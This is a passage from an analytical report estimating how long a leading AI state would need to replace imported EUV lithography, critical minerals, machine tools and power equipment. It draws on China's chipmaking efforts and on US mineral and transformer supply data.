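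No ordinary lamp or laser gives out enough light at that wavelength. ASML's machines drop tiny beads of molten tin through a vacuum, 50,000 a second, and hit each one with a weak laser pulse that flattens it, then a strong one that turns it into plasma at about 200,000°C. The plasma gives off EUV light. The timing has to be right for every bead, for months on end, and the machine has to keep the splattered tin off the nearest mirror. ASML spent years making the light bright enough for mass production, which needed about 250 watts, and did not reach that level until 2017.

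Glass and even air absorb EUV light, so the whole optical path is in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, but still reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3% (0.7¹⁰) is left, so the source must be very bright. The German firm Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, says that if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre. Zeiss takes months to make each mirror.

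The mask and the wafer sit on moving platforms, called stages, that slide in opposite directions during each exposure. The stages accelerate hard enough for the machine to print well over 100 wafers an hour, but they must also stop precisely enough to align each layer with the one below to within a nanometre or two. Drift in the stages would ruin the chips even if the light and mirrors were perfect.

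An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, and ASML buys most of them from other firms. Two German firms, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply the mirrors and the lasers respectively, and the World Economic Forum article calls both firms irreplaceable. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says that keeping out stray particles and managing the hydrogen inside the machine require know-how built up over decades. The machine is also useless without the right photoresist, a market that Japanese firms such as JSR, Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo dominate, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank.

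But some of this network is American. ASML makes the light sources in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013, and builds other parts of the machine in Connecticut. An American effort to copy the machine would therefore start with much of the light source, and the most obvious missing part would be the mirrors.

The Korea Herald reports that ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, at $200 million to $300 million each. ASML's accounts show 44 sold in 2024, so either output has grown quickly or 70 is a little high. Buyers usually wait 12 to 18 months. Samsung recently ordered about 20 for a single fab, and at that rate 70 machines a year would equip only three or four large fabs worldwide.

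### What China has managed since 2019

China has spent years trying to replace the chips and machines that the United States and its allies will not sell it. Its effort is the closest real test of forced replacement in this industry. In 2018 the US government began pressing the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML has never sold one there. In 2019 the United States barred its firms from supplying the electronics company Huawei without a licence, and in 2020 it stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. In 2022 it imposed much wider controls on chipmaking equipment.

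China found a substitute for the chips fairly quickly. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The Canadian firm TechInsights confirmed this by taking one apart. The release came about three years after Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier, and five years after TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips. In December 2025 TechInsights examined a chip from SMIC's next process and found it better, but still clearly behind the 5-nanometre process that TSMC had introduced in 2020. China has improved its chips but has hardly narrowed the gap with TSMC.

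SMIC prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with foreign DUV machines, mostly bought from ASML. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but said its industry still used DUV, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian news report. Huawei hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, partly through better circuit layouts. This is a company target that nobody outside Huawei has been able to test.

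Replacing the machines has gone much more slowly. In July 2026 a Shanghai firm delivered China's first five immersion DUV machines, which hold a film of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. A fab that makes 28-nanometre chips is now testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). ASML was selling machines of this general kind in the late 2000s. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, expects only limited commercial use for now.

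China has also built an EUV prototype. The main evidence is a Reuters investigation, reprinted in MEXC's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* (2025). According to two unnamed people familiar with the project, a laboratory in Shenzhen completed the machine in early 2025, about six years into a national programme. It fills most of a factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the end of 2025. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

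The team that built the machine included former ASML engineers, some working under false names, and Reuters' sources thought that copying it without them would have been nearly impossible. The laboratory also salvaged parts from old ASML machines and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble parts while a camera films each desk. An AI system could presumably learn from the footage, but the project still needed people who had done the work before.

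The mirrors are the main weakness. A Chinese institute got EUV light through the prototype's optics in early 2025, but Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, reports that the institute remains several steps behind Zeiss in accuracy and consistency. The light source is not ready either. In October 2026 a start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made and three to five years from the market. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, finds that the reported performance of this source falls far short of what a chipmaker needs. Ahn, whom Jo also interviewed, suspects that such announcements partly aim to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

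ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercially available chips in 2019. If China had working chips in 2030, it would have made much of the same progress in five years. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China has the advantage of knowing that EUV works. However, a few working chips would not be mass production, which Ahn thinks is unlikely within the next decade.

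China's record may understate or overstate how hard replacement would be for an AI leader. China could keep buying many DUV machines and spare parts for years after the first controls, which a full embargo would prevent. But it had no part in making EUV light sources, its engineers had far weaker AI, and the controls covered many American tools that the United States would still have. As in China, a country cut off from a supplier can probably get usable chips out of the machines it already owns within a few years, but would need far longer to make the machines itself.

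### American attempts at an alternative

Two American start-ups want to make EUV-class light with particle accelerators instead of tin plasma. Both were far from making chips when they announced their plans.

Substrate, a San Francisco company, announced its plans in October 2025, having raised more than $100 million from investors. It uses an accelerator to produce X-rays, which have an even shorter wavelength than EUV light, and plans to run its own fabs and mass-produce chips from 2028. It released images of very fine printed patterns, which are a real result if accurate. But it had shown no working chip at that point, and images of a small area reveal little about how well layers line up or how many wafers the machine can print in an hour, the problems that took ASML so long to solve. Meeting the 2028 date would be remarkable, since the company has to develop a new lithography machine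 and a new chipmaking process at the same time.

xLight, in California, is developing a free-electron laser, in which electrons from an accelerator wiggle between magnets and give off EUV light. One such laser could feed several lithography machines at once. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department agreed to invest up to $150 million in it. Its light would go into ASML's machines, however, so it would make them more productive without making them unnecessary. It would also improve the part for which the United States depends least on Europe.

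Canon offers a different method, which presses the pattern into the resist like a stamp. It delivered a machine to a research consortium in Texas in 2024, but chipmakers have not yet adopted the method for advanced processors. Canon is Japanese, so an American buyer that switched from the Dutch supplier would still depend on a foreign company.

### How far AI could shorten the path

The right-hand column below gives this report's own estimate of how long each step would take if the leader had AI as good as the best human engineers, as many capable robots as it could use on a building site, and no trouble getting permits or power. The estimate also assumes that ASML keeps selling.

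| Step | Recent experience | With very capable AI and robots |
|---|---|---|
| Design and site preparation | 11 months (Arizona, first fab) | 1 to 2 months |
| Shell and cleanroom | 13 to 20 months | 6 to 10 months |
| Waiting for EUV machines | 12 to 18 months, during construction | 10 to 15 months, during construction |
| Installation | Several months | 2 to 4 months |
| Qualifying the process | Up to a year, with the first increase in output | 3 to 5 months |
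| Raising the yield | Often a year or more | 3 to 8 months |

Designing a fab is almost entirely intellectual work and could take weeks, particularly if the leader copied an existing one. Robot crews working day and night could roughly halve the best construction times, though a cleanroom is harder to build quickly than the car plants that builders have finished in six months. Construction would then no longer determine the schedule, because the building could be ready in 7 to 12 months, while the machines would take 10 to 15 months to arrive even if the leader paid other customers for their places in the queue.

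Qualifying the process requires running wafers through all of it at least twice, because the first run will reveal faults and the second has to show that the engineers have fixed them. At six weeks per run, this takes at least three months. Improving yield requires a few more runs.

Adding the wait for machines to the last three steps gives 18 to 32 months for one fab. The first Arizona fab took about 54 months from announcement to volume production. Replacing Taiwan would require more than one fab. The leader could build several at once, but ASML's output would limit how many it could equip each year. If EUV machines were available, replacing essential leading-edge supply would therefore plausibly take two to four years. It would take closer to two years if Intel and TSMC's Arizona site already met a large part of essential demand, and closer to four if the leader needed many new fabs or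 had lost the help of TSMC's engineers.

Without ASML, four steps would have to follow one another, at least in part. These figures are also an original estimate, and much rougher.

| Step | Years |
|---|---|
| Making mirrors good enough to print chips | 2 to 4 |
| Getting the light source, mirrors and stages to work together reliably | 1 to 2 |
| Building the first 20 or so machines | 1 to 2 |
| Installing them, qualifying the process and raising the yield | 0.7 to 1.4 |

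Rebuilding leading-edge chip production would take roughly five to ten years in total. The leading state could build the fabs while it developed the machines, so construction would add no time. The mirrors would take longest because each attempt takes months of polishing, coating and measuring, and because the instruments that check the polish have to be nearly as exact as the mirrors. AI could plan each attempt better, and the state could polish many mirrors at once, but the state would still have only a few rounds a year to learn from.

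A new kind of lithography that avoided such mirrors could shorten the estimated time, and Substrate might have one. The estimate could also be too low, because it depends on a country with excellent AI and a working American light source doing in a few years what took ASML almost two decades. Nobody has yet seen AI speed up the development of a machine this complex. With today's AI and workforce, ten to fifteen years would be a safer guess.

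If half of the leader's existing EUV machines were still running after four to five years, they might almost cover the gap at the optimistic end of the range. They would probably fail sooner without ASML. Tin gradually dirties the mirror nearest the plasma, so operators have to replace the mirror periodically, and ASML's own engineers do much of the maintenance. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines at TSMC. A leader that expected a dispute would want to buy spare mirrors and train its own repair crews well in advance.

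### Making do with older chips

A country without EUV machines can still make 7-nanometre chips with DUV. TSMC began doing so commercially in 2018, and its 7-nanometre chips included Nvidia's A100, which was reportedly used to train GPT-4. So an embargo on EUV machines would not by itself keep the leader from making useful AI chips. But ASML also dominates the market for DUV machines, and the main alternative, Nikon, is Japanese. The leader would need a good stock of DUV machines or Japan's cooperation.

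Older chips use more electricity for the same work. TSMC expects its next generation, A14, to use 25 to 30% less power than 2-nanometre chips at the same speed, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). If each of the three steps from 7 nanometres to 2 saved about as much, a 7-nanometre chip would need 2.4 to 2.9 times as much power as a 2-nanometre one. A one-gigawatt data centre using 7-nanometre chips would then do only as much work as a 340 to 420 megawatt one using 2-nanometre chips. Better designs can recover some of this loss, though a rival with newer fabs could use the same designs.

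The leader would also need more chips, since fewer transistors fit on each, and making them would be harder if it tried to go beyond 7 nanometres with DUV. ORF Middle East points out that printing a layer several times raises the cost, the production time and the chance of defects. If each printing ruined 0.5% of the chips and 20 layers needed fine patterns, 90% of the chips would survive with one printing per layer, but only 67% with four. According to The Korea Herald, this method already puts financial pressure on SMIC and other Chinese firms.

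A government at odds with its suppliers could accept those losses for military systems and its most important AI work. Accepting them would be harder if it had to replace all of its AI computing, or if its lead depended on having more computing power than a rival that could still buy from ASML. In those cases, an embargo on EUV machines would not stop the leader's AI, but it could let a rival catch up before the new machines were ready.

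## Minerals and refined materials

Chips, magnets, motors and cables all require refined minerals. A country can run short of a refined material because it has no ore worth mining, because it has ore but no mine, or because it mines the ore but has no plant that can refine it. Refineries are usually quicker to build than mines, and ore deposits can't be built, so the time the leading state needs to replace imports depends heavily on which of these applies.

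The standard American figures on mineral import reliance come from *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026), the US Geological Survey's yearly review of more than 90 minerals. It reports net import reliance, which is roughly imports minus exports as a share of consumption. *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold* lists 16 minerals with 100% net import reliance. The table shows four materials with different problems.

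| Material | Import reliance, 2025 | US use per year | Ore in the United States | What is missing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 57% | 2.2 million tonnes | Plenty | Smelters, then mines |
| Natural graphite | 100% | 71,000 tonnes | Enough for current needs | An open mine |
| Gallium | 100% | 19 tonnes | Traces in zinc ore | Plants to recover it |
| Heavy rare earths | 100% | About 100 tonnes, plus what arrives inside finished goods | Some, but very little at the main mine | Separation plants, then richer ore |

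### Which limit binds

American mines produced about a million tonnes of copper in 2025. The United States exported 340,000 tonnes as concentrate, a powder of ore minerals, and has only two smelters that process ore, according to *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026). If it had smelted all its own concentrate in 2024, its import reliance would have been about 27% instead of 45%. The 2025 import reliance figure, 57%, probably overstates the country's dependence on foreign copper, because refined imports nearly doubled amid uncertainty about tariffs and some of that copper may have gone into unreported stockpiles.

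The ore itself is plentiful. US reserves, meaning ore that companies could mine at a profit today, would cover about 20 years of consumption. *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) also counts resources, meaning deposits that are less certain or less profitable, and puts the US total at 275 million tonnes, more than Canada and Australia have together.

China produces only about 8% of the world's copper concentrate but 48% of its smelted copper, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Protecting Existing US and Allied Copper Smelting Capacity*. New smelters take a few years to build. One in Georgia, which processes scrap, started up in 2025, a little over three years after ground-breaking. But there are now so many smelters that the fees they earn have fallen to record lows, and those in the United States and allied countries may close. The leading state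 might have to subsidise its existing smelters before it adds any.

The step the United States lacks in graphite production is mining; it last produced flake graphite, the kind used in batteries, in 1979. Stewart (2026), in *Graphite (Natural)*, describes American resources as relatively small, but a single planned mine in Alaska would produce 175,000 tonnes of concentrate a year, about two and a half times what the country now consumes. Cheap imports are a large part of why nobody has opened a mine. China mines 82% of the world's natural graphite, and the average price of imported flake fell from $1,330 a tonne in 2021 to $1,000 in 2025. In February 2026 the US government finalised duties of about 160% on Chinese graphite, which Titan Mining, a would-be producer, welcomed (Mining Weekly, *Titan Mining welcomes 160% US duties on Chinese graphite imports*, 2026).

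Gallium, which is used in radar and other specialised chips, is not mined on its own. Refiners recover it while processing bauxite (the ore of aluminium) or zinc ore, and no American plant has recovered it this way since 1987, as Schnebele (2026) reports in *Gallium*. Some American zinc ore contains up to 50 grams of gallium a tonne. At that grade, 380,000 tonnes of ore would hold a year's supply, although a plant would recover only part of it. The main obstacle is therefore a lack of recovery equipment, and the government has begun to pay for demonstration plants.

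Heavy rare earths are the hardest of the four to replace. Rare earths are a family of chemically similar metals, and two of the heavier ones, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets strong when they get hot. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, reports that at least five companies were developing American processing plants in 2025 but that none produced steady commercial quantities. The country's main rare-earth mine, Mountain Pass in California, also yields little of the heavy elements. It produced most of the 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in American concentrate that year, but heavy elements make up less than 0.1% of its ore's rare-earth content. That comes to at most about 50 tonnes of heavy elements, half of what the country imports directly. Mineral sands in the south-eastern states and some clays in Brazil are richer in them.

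The official figure for all rare earths together, 67%, doesn't show this because it is calculated by weight. A kilogram of cerium oxide, worth $1.71, counts as much as a kilogram of terbium oxide, worth about $1,010.

### How a plant separates rare earths

Rare earths occur together and behave almost identically in chemical reactions, which makes it laborious to separate them. A typical plant works in four steps:

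1. Workers crush the ore and float off the useful minerals to make a concentrate.
2. They leach the concentrate, usually after roasting it. Acid dissolves the rare earths, and further treatment removes iron and, in some ores, radioactive thorium.
3. They mix the solution with an oily liquid containing a chemical that binds the heavier rare earths slightly more readily than the lighter ones. The oil then floats to the top and carries a little more of the heavier elements with it. This is one stage of solvent extraction, and the plant repeats it many times, with the oil and the watery solution flowing in opposite directions.
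4. Acid strips each element out of the oil. Workers turn it into a solid and bake it to make an oxide.

Step 3 needs so much equipment because separating neighbouring elements takes many stages. Suppose each stage doubles the ratio of one element to its neighbour. Starting from equal amounts, ten stages give a ratio of about 1,000 to 1, or 99.9% purity. Getting the other element equally pure takes another ten. If a stage multiplies the ratio by only 1.5, roughly what plants achieve with neodymium and praseodymium, the total rises from 20 stages to 34. These are theoretical minimums, and a working plant needs more because it constantly draws off product. It also has to make several such separations to isolate an element like dysprosium, so a full plant can have many hundreds of stages.

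This arrangement is slow to adjust. If liquid spends half an hour in each of 300 stages, a change at one end takes about six days to reach the other, and the mixture needs several passes to settle. An engineer who changes the acidity may not know the full result for weeks. AI could model the chemistry well, since the equations are public, and sensors along the way would give earlier warning of mistakes, but the final adjustments would still have to wait for liquid to move through the stages.

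China did not always dominate this work. In the USGS's 1996 edition, the United States was a close second to China in rare-earth production. By then, Chinese plants had low costs, loose rules on waste, and a method the chemist Xu Guangxian had developed in the 1970s for calculating how many stages a separation needs. Mountain Pass stopped separating rare earths in 1998 after spills of contaminated water, and the mine closed in 2002. After that, few Western engineers had anywhere to practise, while Chinese engineers ran more and more plants on many different ores. China also restricts exports of the technology.

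Separating rare earths is easier to learn than making lithography mirrors or T-glass. Lynas, an Australian company, separated its first dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025. The head of one mining company told S&P Global that the tightest points in the supply chain were processing, refining and qualification, in which customers test the material. This testing takes time beyond that needed to get a plant running.

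### What Mountain Pass has achieved

MP Materials restarted mining at Mountain Pass around the beginning of 2018, after the previous owner went bankrupt, and at first sent its concentrate to China for separation. It planned to restart separation on site in 2022 and did so in 2023. In 2024 it made about 1,300 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide, the main rare-earth ingredient of strong magnets. It had designed the plant to produce roughly 6,000 tonnes a year.

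MP was about a year late and at first slow to increase output, but output has since grown substantially. Johnston (2026) estimates in *Rare Earths* that American production of rare-earth compounds, most of them light, rose from 95 tonnes in 2022 to 4,300 in 2024 and 8,900 in 2025. MP benefited from the unfinished work of its predecessor, which had spent more than $1 billion on the site. Even so, it took about seven years after the mine reopened to separate a sixth of the rare earths that the country mines.

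Heavy rare earths have taken longer. The US defence department gave MP $35 million towards a heavy separation plant in February 2022 and lent it another $150 million in August 2025. At the time of the loan, MP hoped to start up the plant in mid-2026. If the leader had suitable ore, experienced staff from MP or Lynas, and AI to design and tune the circuits, it could perhaps build enough heavy separation capacity for its essential needs in two to four years. This guess assumes that the leader could buy ore from Australia, Brazil or another friendly country while it developed its own.

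### China's export controls

In April 2025 China tightened its export controls on seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. In October it added five more, and in November it suspended the October controls until November 2026. The April controls were still in force in December 2025, although China had begun to issue general licences to selected exporters. China also introduced export controls on gallium in August 2023, banned all gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, and lifted that ban for a year in November 2025.

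The controls raised prices more clearly than they reduced supplies. S&P Global reports that on 31 March 2026 Platts, a price-reporting service, put dysprosium oxide delivered to North America at $1,200 a kilogram. The average price in 2025, before shipping, was $239, according to Johnston. But Johnston estimates that American imports of heavy rare-earth compounds and metals rose from 74 tonnes in 2024 to 100 in 2025. Imports of gallium metal more than doubled, from 11 tonnes to 25, although China's ban applied for all but a few weeks of 2025.

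Some buyers were probably stockpiling, and a shortage that shuts one factory for a month may not show up in yearly totals. But these figures suggest that a ban on such small quantities is hard to enforce when other countries can still buy and resell them. A state could also afford the higher prices. At $1,200 a kilogram, 100 tonnes of dysprosium oxide would cost $120 million, about what a single large lithography machine cost a few years ago. A stricter embargo that also covered resellers would do more damage.

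An alternative supply of gallium might appear quickly. Schnebele estimates that idle plants in countries including Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan could make about 100 tonnes a year, five times what American industry uses. The plants might need repairs, and their owners would want a guaranteed price, because China could undercut them again as soon as it resumed exports.

### From discovery to production

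Mines take much longer to develop than refineries. Manalo (2023), an analyst at S&P Global, found that 127 precious and base metal mines took an average of 15.7 years to go from discovery to commercial production, with a range of 6 to 32. The mines started producing between 2002 and 2023, on deposits discovered since 1980. The sample excludes mines with incomplete records and those that shared the infrastructure of an older mine. Bonakdarpour and colleagues divide the time from discovery to production into phases, but they group exploration with the studies that follow it.

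| Phase, average years | All 127 mines | 34 copper mines | 13 nickel mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration and studies | 11.9 | 12.4 | 11.0 |
| Decision to build | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Construction to start-up | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Total | 15.7 | 16.2 | 17.5 |

Construction therefore accounts for only about a seventh of the total. Some of the rest is desk work, such as mapping the deposit from drill results, designing the mine and estimating its costs. Very capable AI could do most of that in weeks. Drilling takes longer, but a company with enough money can run many rigs at once. Testing how to process the ore requires real samples.

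Much of the time needed to develop a mine is also spent waiting. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years to develop. Twelve of those years came after the studies were complete, partly because its owners had trouble raising money. The leading state could remove the funding delay by paying for the mine itself.

Mines seem to take longer to open than they used to, but probably not by as much as is often claimed. Manalo (2024) finds that the time from discovery to opening rose from 12.7 years for mines that opened in 2005–09 to 17.9 years for those that opened in 2020–23. In *From Discovery to Delay*, Manalo (2026) gives an average of 14 years for 203 operating mines and nearly 30 years for 29 that have yet to open, and says the second figure is five times what mines needed in the 1990s. That comparison is misleading because the study includes only deposits discovered since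 1990, so a mine that opened in 1999 cannot have taken more than nine years. The same bias may account for part of the increase in the 2024 study.

The American average depends even more on which mines one counts. It is 13 years for the three mines in Manalo's 2023 sample. Bonakdarpour and colleagues get 29 years by adding ten projects that had not opened, using 2030 as the start date for those whose owners had not given one. Manalo (2025), in *From 6 years to 18 years*, puts the average at 19.1 years. According to Mining Weekly's *US mine development timeline second-longest in world, S&P Global says*, the National Mining Association, an industry lobby group, paid for part of Bonakdarpour and colleagues' study. S&P Global says the association did not supply any data.

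The United States already knows of many deposits, so these averages don't measure how long replacement would take. Explorers found the Resolution copper deposit in Arizona in 1995, and the company behind the Alaskan graphite mine finished its feasibility study in 2025. A deposit at that stage still needs permits, construction and an initial ramp-up in output. Once an ordinary open-pit mine has its permits, it seems possible for robot crews working around the clock to complete construction and ramp-up in two to three years. Resolution would take longer because its ore lies about a kilometre underground. With very capable AI, finding and developing a new deposit might take four to seven years, though nobody has tried.

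### Poorer ore

Binder argues that geology will not hold back growth, first on grounds of cost. Binder puts mining at only about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its costs has little effect on the whole economy. The share is closer to 4% in the industries that supply new capital, which is still small.

Copper is the most important case, because miners have already used up much of the richest ore. The ore they mined in 1900 was typically about 2% copper, and the average is now about 0.5%. Binder assumes that the capital needed to mine a tonne of metal rises in inverse proportion to the grade, since miners must dig and crush twice as much rock when it is half as rich. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of machines and buildings would require mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history.

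| World economy | Copper in the poorest ore mined | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today's size | 0.5% | 1 |
| Twice as large | 0.37% | 1.35 times |
| Five times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| Ten times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The cost of the whole process may rise a little less steeply than this as ore gets poorer, because smelting a tonne of concentrate costs the same however poor the original ore was. For iron, Binder expects an increase of at most 1.4 times even in an economy ten times as large. He estimates that higher mining costs for the main metals would lower the growth rate of his automated economy by about 0.02 a year, from 0.79. The only resource he expects to run out is cheap oil.

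Costs might not keep rising smoothly beyond the end of the table. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals such as copper occur in two very different forms. Some of the metal forms its own mineral grains, which miners can crush free and float off. Nearly all the rest is single atoms scattered through ordinary rock, where they replace other elements in the crystals. Extracting these would mean breaking down the whole rock chemically, which would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. There is little in between, so costs would jump at what geologists call the mineralogical barrier, which probably lies at around 0.1% copper. Aluminium and iron are so common that they have no such barrier.

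If copper output grew to ten times today's level, miners would be working ore with 0.15% copper, close to the barrier. This would limit very long growth, but only after the world economy had doubled more than three times. A leading state that only wanted to replace its current copper imports would stay far from that limit.

### Why world reserves are not enough

A leading state would reach the limits of its own mineral supply before the world's. If the American economy grew tenfold and used as much copper per unit of output as it does now, it would need 22 million tonnes a year. At that rate, its 47 million tonnes of reserves would last about two years, and its 275 million tonnes of reserves and resources combined would last about twelve. The world has about 980 million tonnes in reserves, but most of that is in countries such as Chile, Peru and Australia, and the leading state would have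 to stay on good terms with some of them or take the ore by force.

Reserve figures are also less reliable than they appear. In May 2026 the USGS corrected its estimate of Brazil's rare-earth reserves from 21 million tonnes to 11 million, though the deposits themselves had not changed (*Revision History for U.S. Geological Survey Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*, 2026).

The supply of metals that come only as by-products also depends on how much of another metal is mined. Most cobalt comes from copper and nickel mines, and companies will rarely open one because of a higher cobalt price alone. This limit matters less when refiners recover only a little of the by-product that passes through their plants. The world mines about 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year, with an average of 50 grams of gallium per tonne, or some 22,500 tonnes in all. Refiners recover about 900 tonnes, or 4%, so world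 gallium output could grow many times over without any new bauxite mines. But a country needs alumina or zinc refineries to recover more gallium, and the United States has few left.

As with chips, a material can be hard to do without even when little is spent on it. American firms spent only about $15 million on imported gallium metal in 2025, yet Schnebele reports that gallium has no effective substitute in many military uses.

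### Substitutes and scrap

A government can sometimes do without a material it badly needs if it accepts a surprisingly high expense. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project ran short of copper for the magnets that separated uranium, so it borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury for the windings instead. Silver would normally have been far too expensive for this use, but the magnets worked, and the Treasury eventually got nearly all of the silver back.

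Aluminium is the usual substitute for copper. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Aluminium-wound motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large as copper-wound ones. Substitution therefore limits the harm a copper shortage could do to the world as a whole. It helps the United States less, because American bauxite generally contains too much silica to be suitable. The country would be replacing imported copper with imported bauxite or aluminium, unless it learned to extract aluminium from its abundant clay, which would cost more. Smelting aluminium also takes roughly 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne.

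Synthetic graphite can replace natural graphite in batteries, and factories can make it from petroleum coke, a by-product of oil refining that the United States produces in large amounts. This makes graphite the easiest of the four to replace, although China also makes most of the synthetic kind. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but store about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size. Manufacturers can reduce the dysprosium in each magnet more easily than they can switch to ferrite, and Japanese firms did so after China cut their supplies in 2010. AI may find better magnet materials, but they would face the same delays as other laboratory discoveries in reaching mass production.

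Recycling statistics overstate how much scrap would help in an embargo. Scrap provides about 30% of America's copper supply, but more than four-fifths of that is factory offcuts, which only return metal the factories had already bought. Copper from discarded products covers about 7% of consumption. The USGS reports that small quantities of heavy rare earths are recovered from magnets and that no gallium is recovered from discarded products, though a plant in New York reprocesses gallium offcuts.

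Fast growth would make recycling even less important. Suppose copper stays in use for 20 years and the amount going into new products doubles every four years. The copper coming out of old products would then equal what manufacturers used five doublings earlier, or about 3% of what they need now. Recycling would help most at the start, when the leader needed a few tonnes of a rare material. Old hard drives and electric motors contain a lot of magnet material compared with 100 tonnes a year, but recovering it would require collecting them and taking them apart, which is tedious work that would suit robots.

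### Exploration with AI

There is less evidence on whether AI can find new ore. The USGS is remapping US minerals with airborne instruments and what it calls novel AI techniques, but the maps only show promising places to drill. KoBold Metals, an American company that uses AI to choose drilling sites, announced in 2024 that Mingomba in Zambia was a very large, rich copper deposit. Earlier explorers had found copper there, so KoBold's contribution was to show how much there was and where. The company hoped to begin production in the early 2030s, so even if AI had saved it several years of drilling, opening the mine would still take most of a decade.

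New discoveries would make little difference to copper or graphite, since American companies have not yet developed the deposits they know about. They could matter more for the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium. A rich domestic source would let the leader supply its own separation plants without relying on Brazil, Australia or Myanmar, and AI might find one by analyzing old drilling records and mine waste, without much new drilling.

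## Machinery, electricity and permits

Fabs, refineries and gearbox factories use very different technologies, but they all need machinery, electricity and permits. If the leading state tried to replace several imports at once, its new plants would compete with one another, and with AI data centres, for all three.

### Machine tools

Machine tools are the lathes, milling machines and grinders that cut metal to shape. They make the parts of other machines, including other machine tools, so machinery has to expand first in Binder's model of the transition.

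Increasing the precision of machines is harder than increasing their number. A grinder that moves along a slightly curved track puts the same curve into everything it makes. Makers of the best machines therefore have to make tracks and screws more accurate than their own tools can cut, partly by having skilled workers scrape away high spots a few micrometres at a time. A workshop that works to the nearest micrometre must also keep its temperature almost constant, because a metre of steel grows by about 12 micrometres when it warms by one degree Celsius.

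Japanese, German and Swiss firms make most of the world's most precise machine tools. China makes more machine tools than any other country but still imports many of its best ones. The United States was the largest producer until the early 1980s, and trade estimates suggest that imports now account for more than half of what American buyers spend on machine tools. The country still has a useful base to build on, including Haas, which makes ordinary milling machines and lathes in large numbers in California, and a big factory in Kentucky run by the Japanese firm Mazak.

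A cutoff would mainly limit expansion, as with lithography machines, because a well-kept machine tool can last for decades. The leader could also move general-purpose machines from car parts to more urgent work. With very capable AI and robots, it could plausibly make enough ordinary lathes and mills within a year or two, because American firms already make good ones. The finest grinders would take longer, and the extra time depends largely on how much of the scrapers' skill nobody has written down.

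### Waiting for transformers and turbines

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity, and a large factory cannot use grid power without one. American buyers waited about 50 weeks for a transformer in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, a group of business and local government leaders who advise the president on infrastructure. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* gives average waits in mid-2025 of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units, which raise a power station's voltage to suit the grid. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reported waits of up to four years for the largest units.

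Most of the large ones are foreign. NIAC estimates that American plants make only about 20% of them.

Waits for large gas turbines are even longer. An executive at Mitsubishi Power says in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) that waits have risen from two years just after the pandemic to five or more. Three firms dominate the market. Jaffe (2026) puts their backlogs at 116 gigawatts for GE Vernova (American), 69 for Siemens Energy (German) and 35 for Mitsubishi (Japanese). Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031.

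The United States is less exposed here than in transformers, because GE Vernova builds many of its turbines in South Carolina.

### Queue time and build time

Binder's construction lags leave out time spent in queues like these, and he counts only three months for a power transformer.

The manufacturing process partly supports him. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014) describes how workers build a core from thin sheets of special steel, wind copper conductors around it and dry the assembly, because moisture weakens the insulation. They must finish the tank before the drying ends, or the core will start to absorb moisture again. Then they assemble the transformer in a very clean room and test it. In 2010 American manufacturers delivered 5 to 12 months after an order, and that time included design and buying materials. Fayyaz (2026), in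 *24+ Month Lead Times*, gives 7 to 14 months for the years before the pandemic. If making a transformer takes no longer now, between half and three-quarters of the 128-week wait is time spent in the queue.

Buyers may be able to avoid some of that queue even without new factories. Patrick Tarver, a broker, told Power Magazine that there is no shortage, and he offers standard substation transformers within 12 to 14 months of agreeing the drawings. He blames buyers who only deal with suppliers on their approved lists. Tarver earns 12 to 15% on each sale, so he has an interest in this view, but the Department of Energy notes that getting onto an approved list can take several years. A government could shorten that process, at the risk of buying some transformers that fail.

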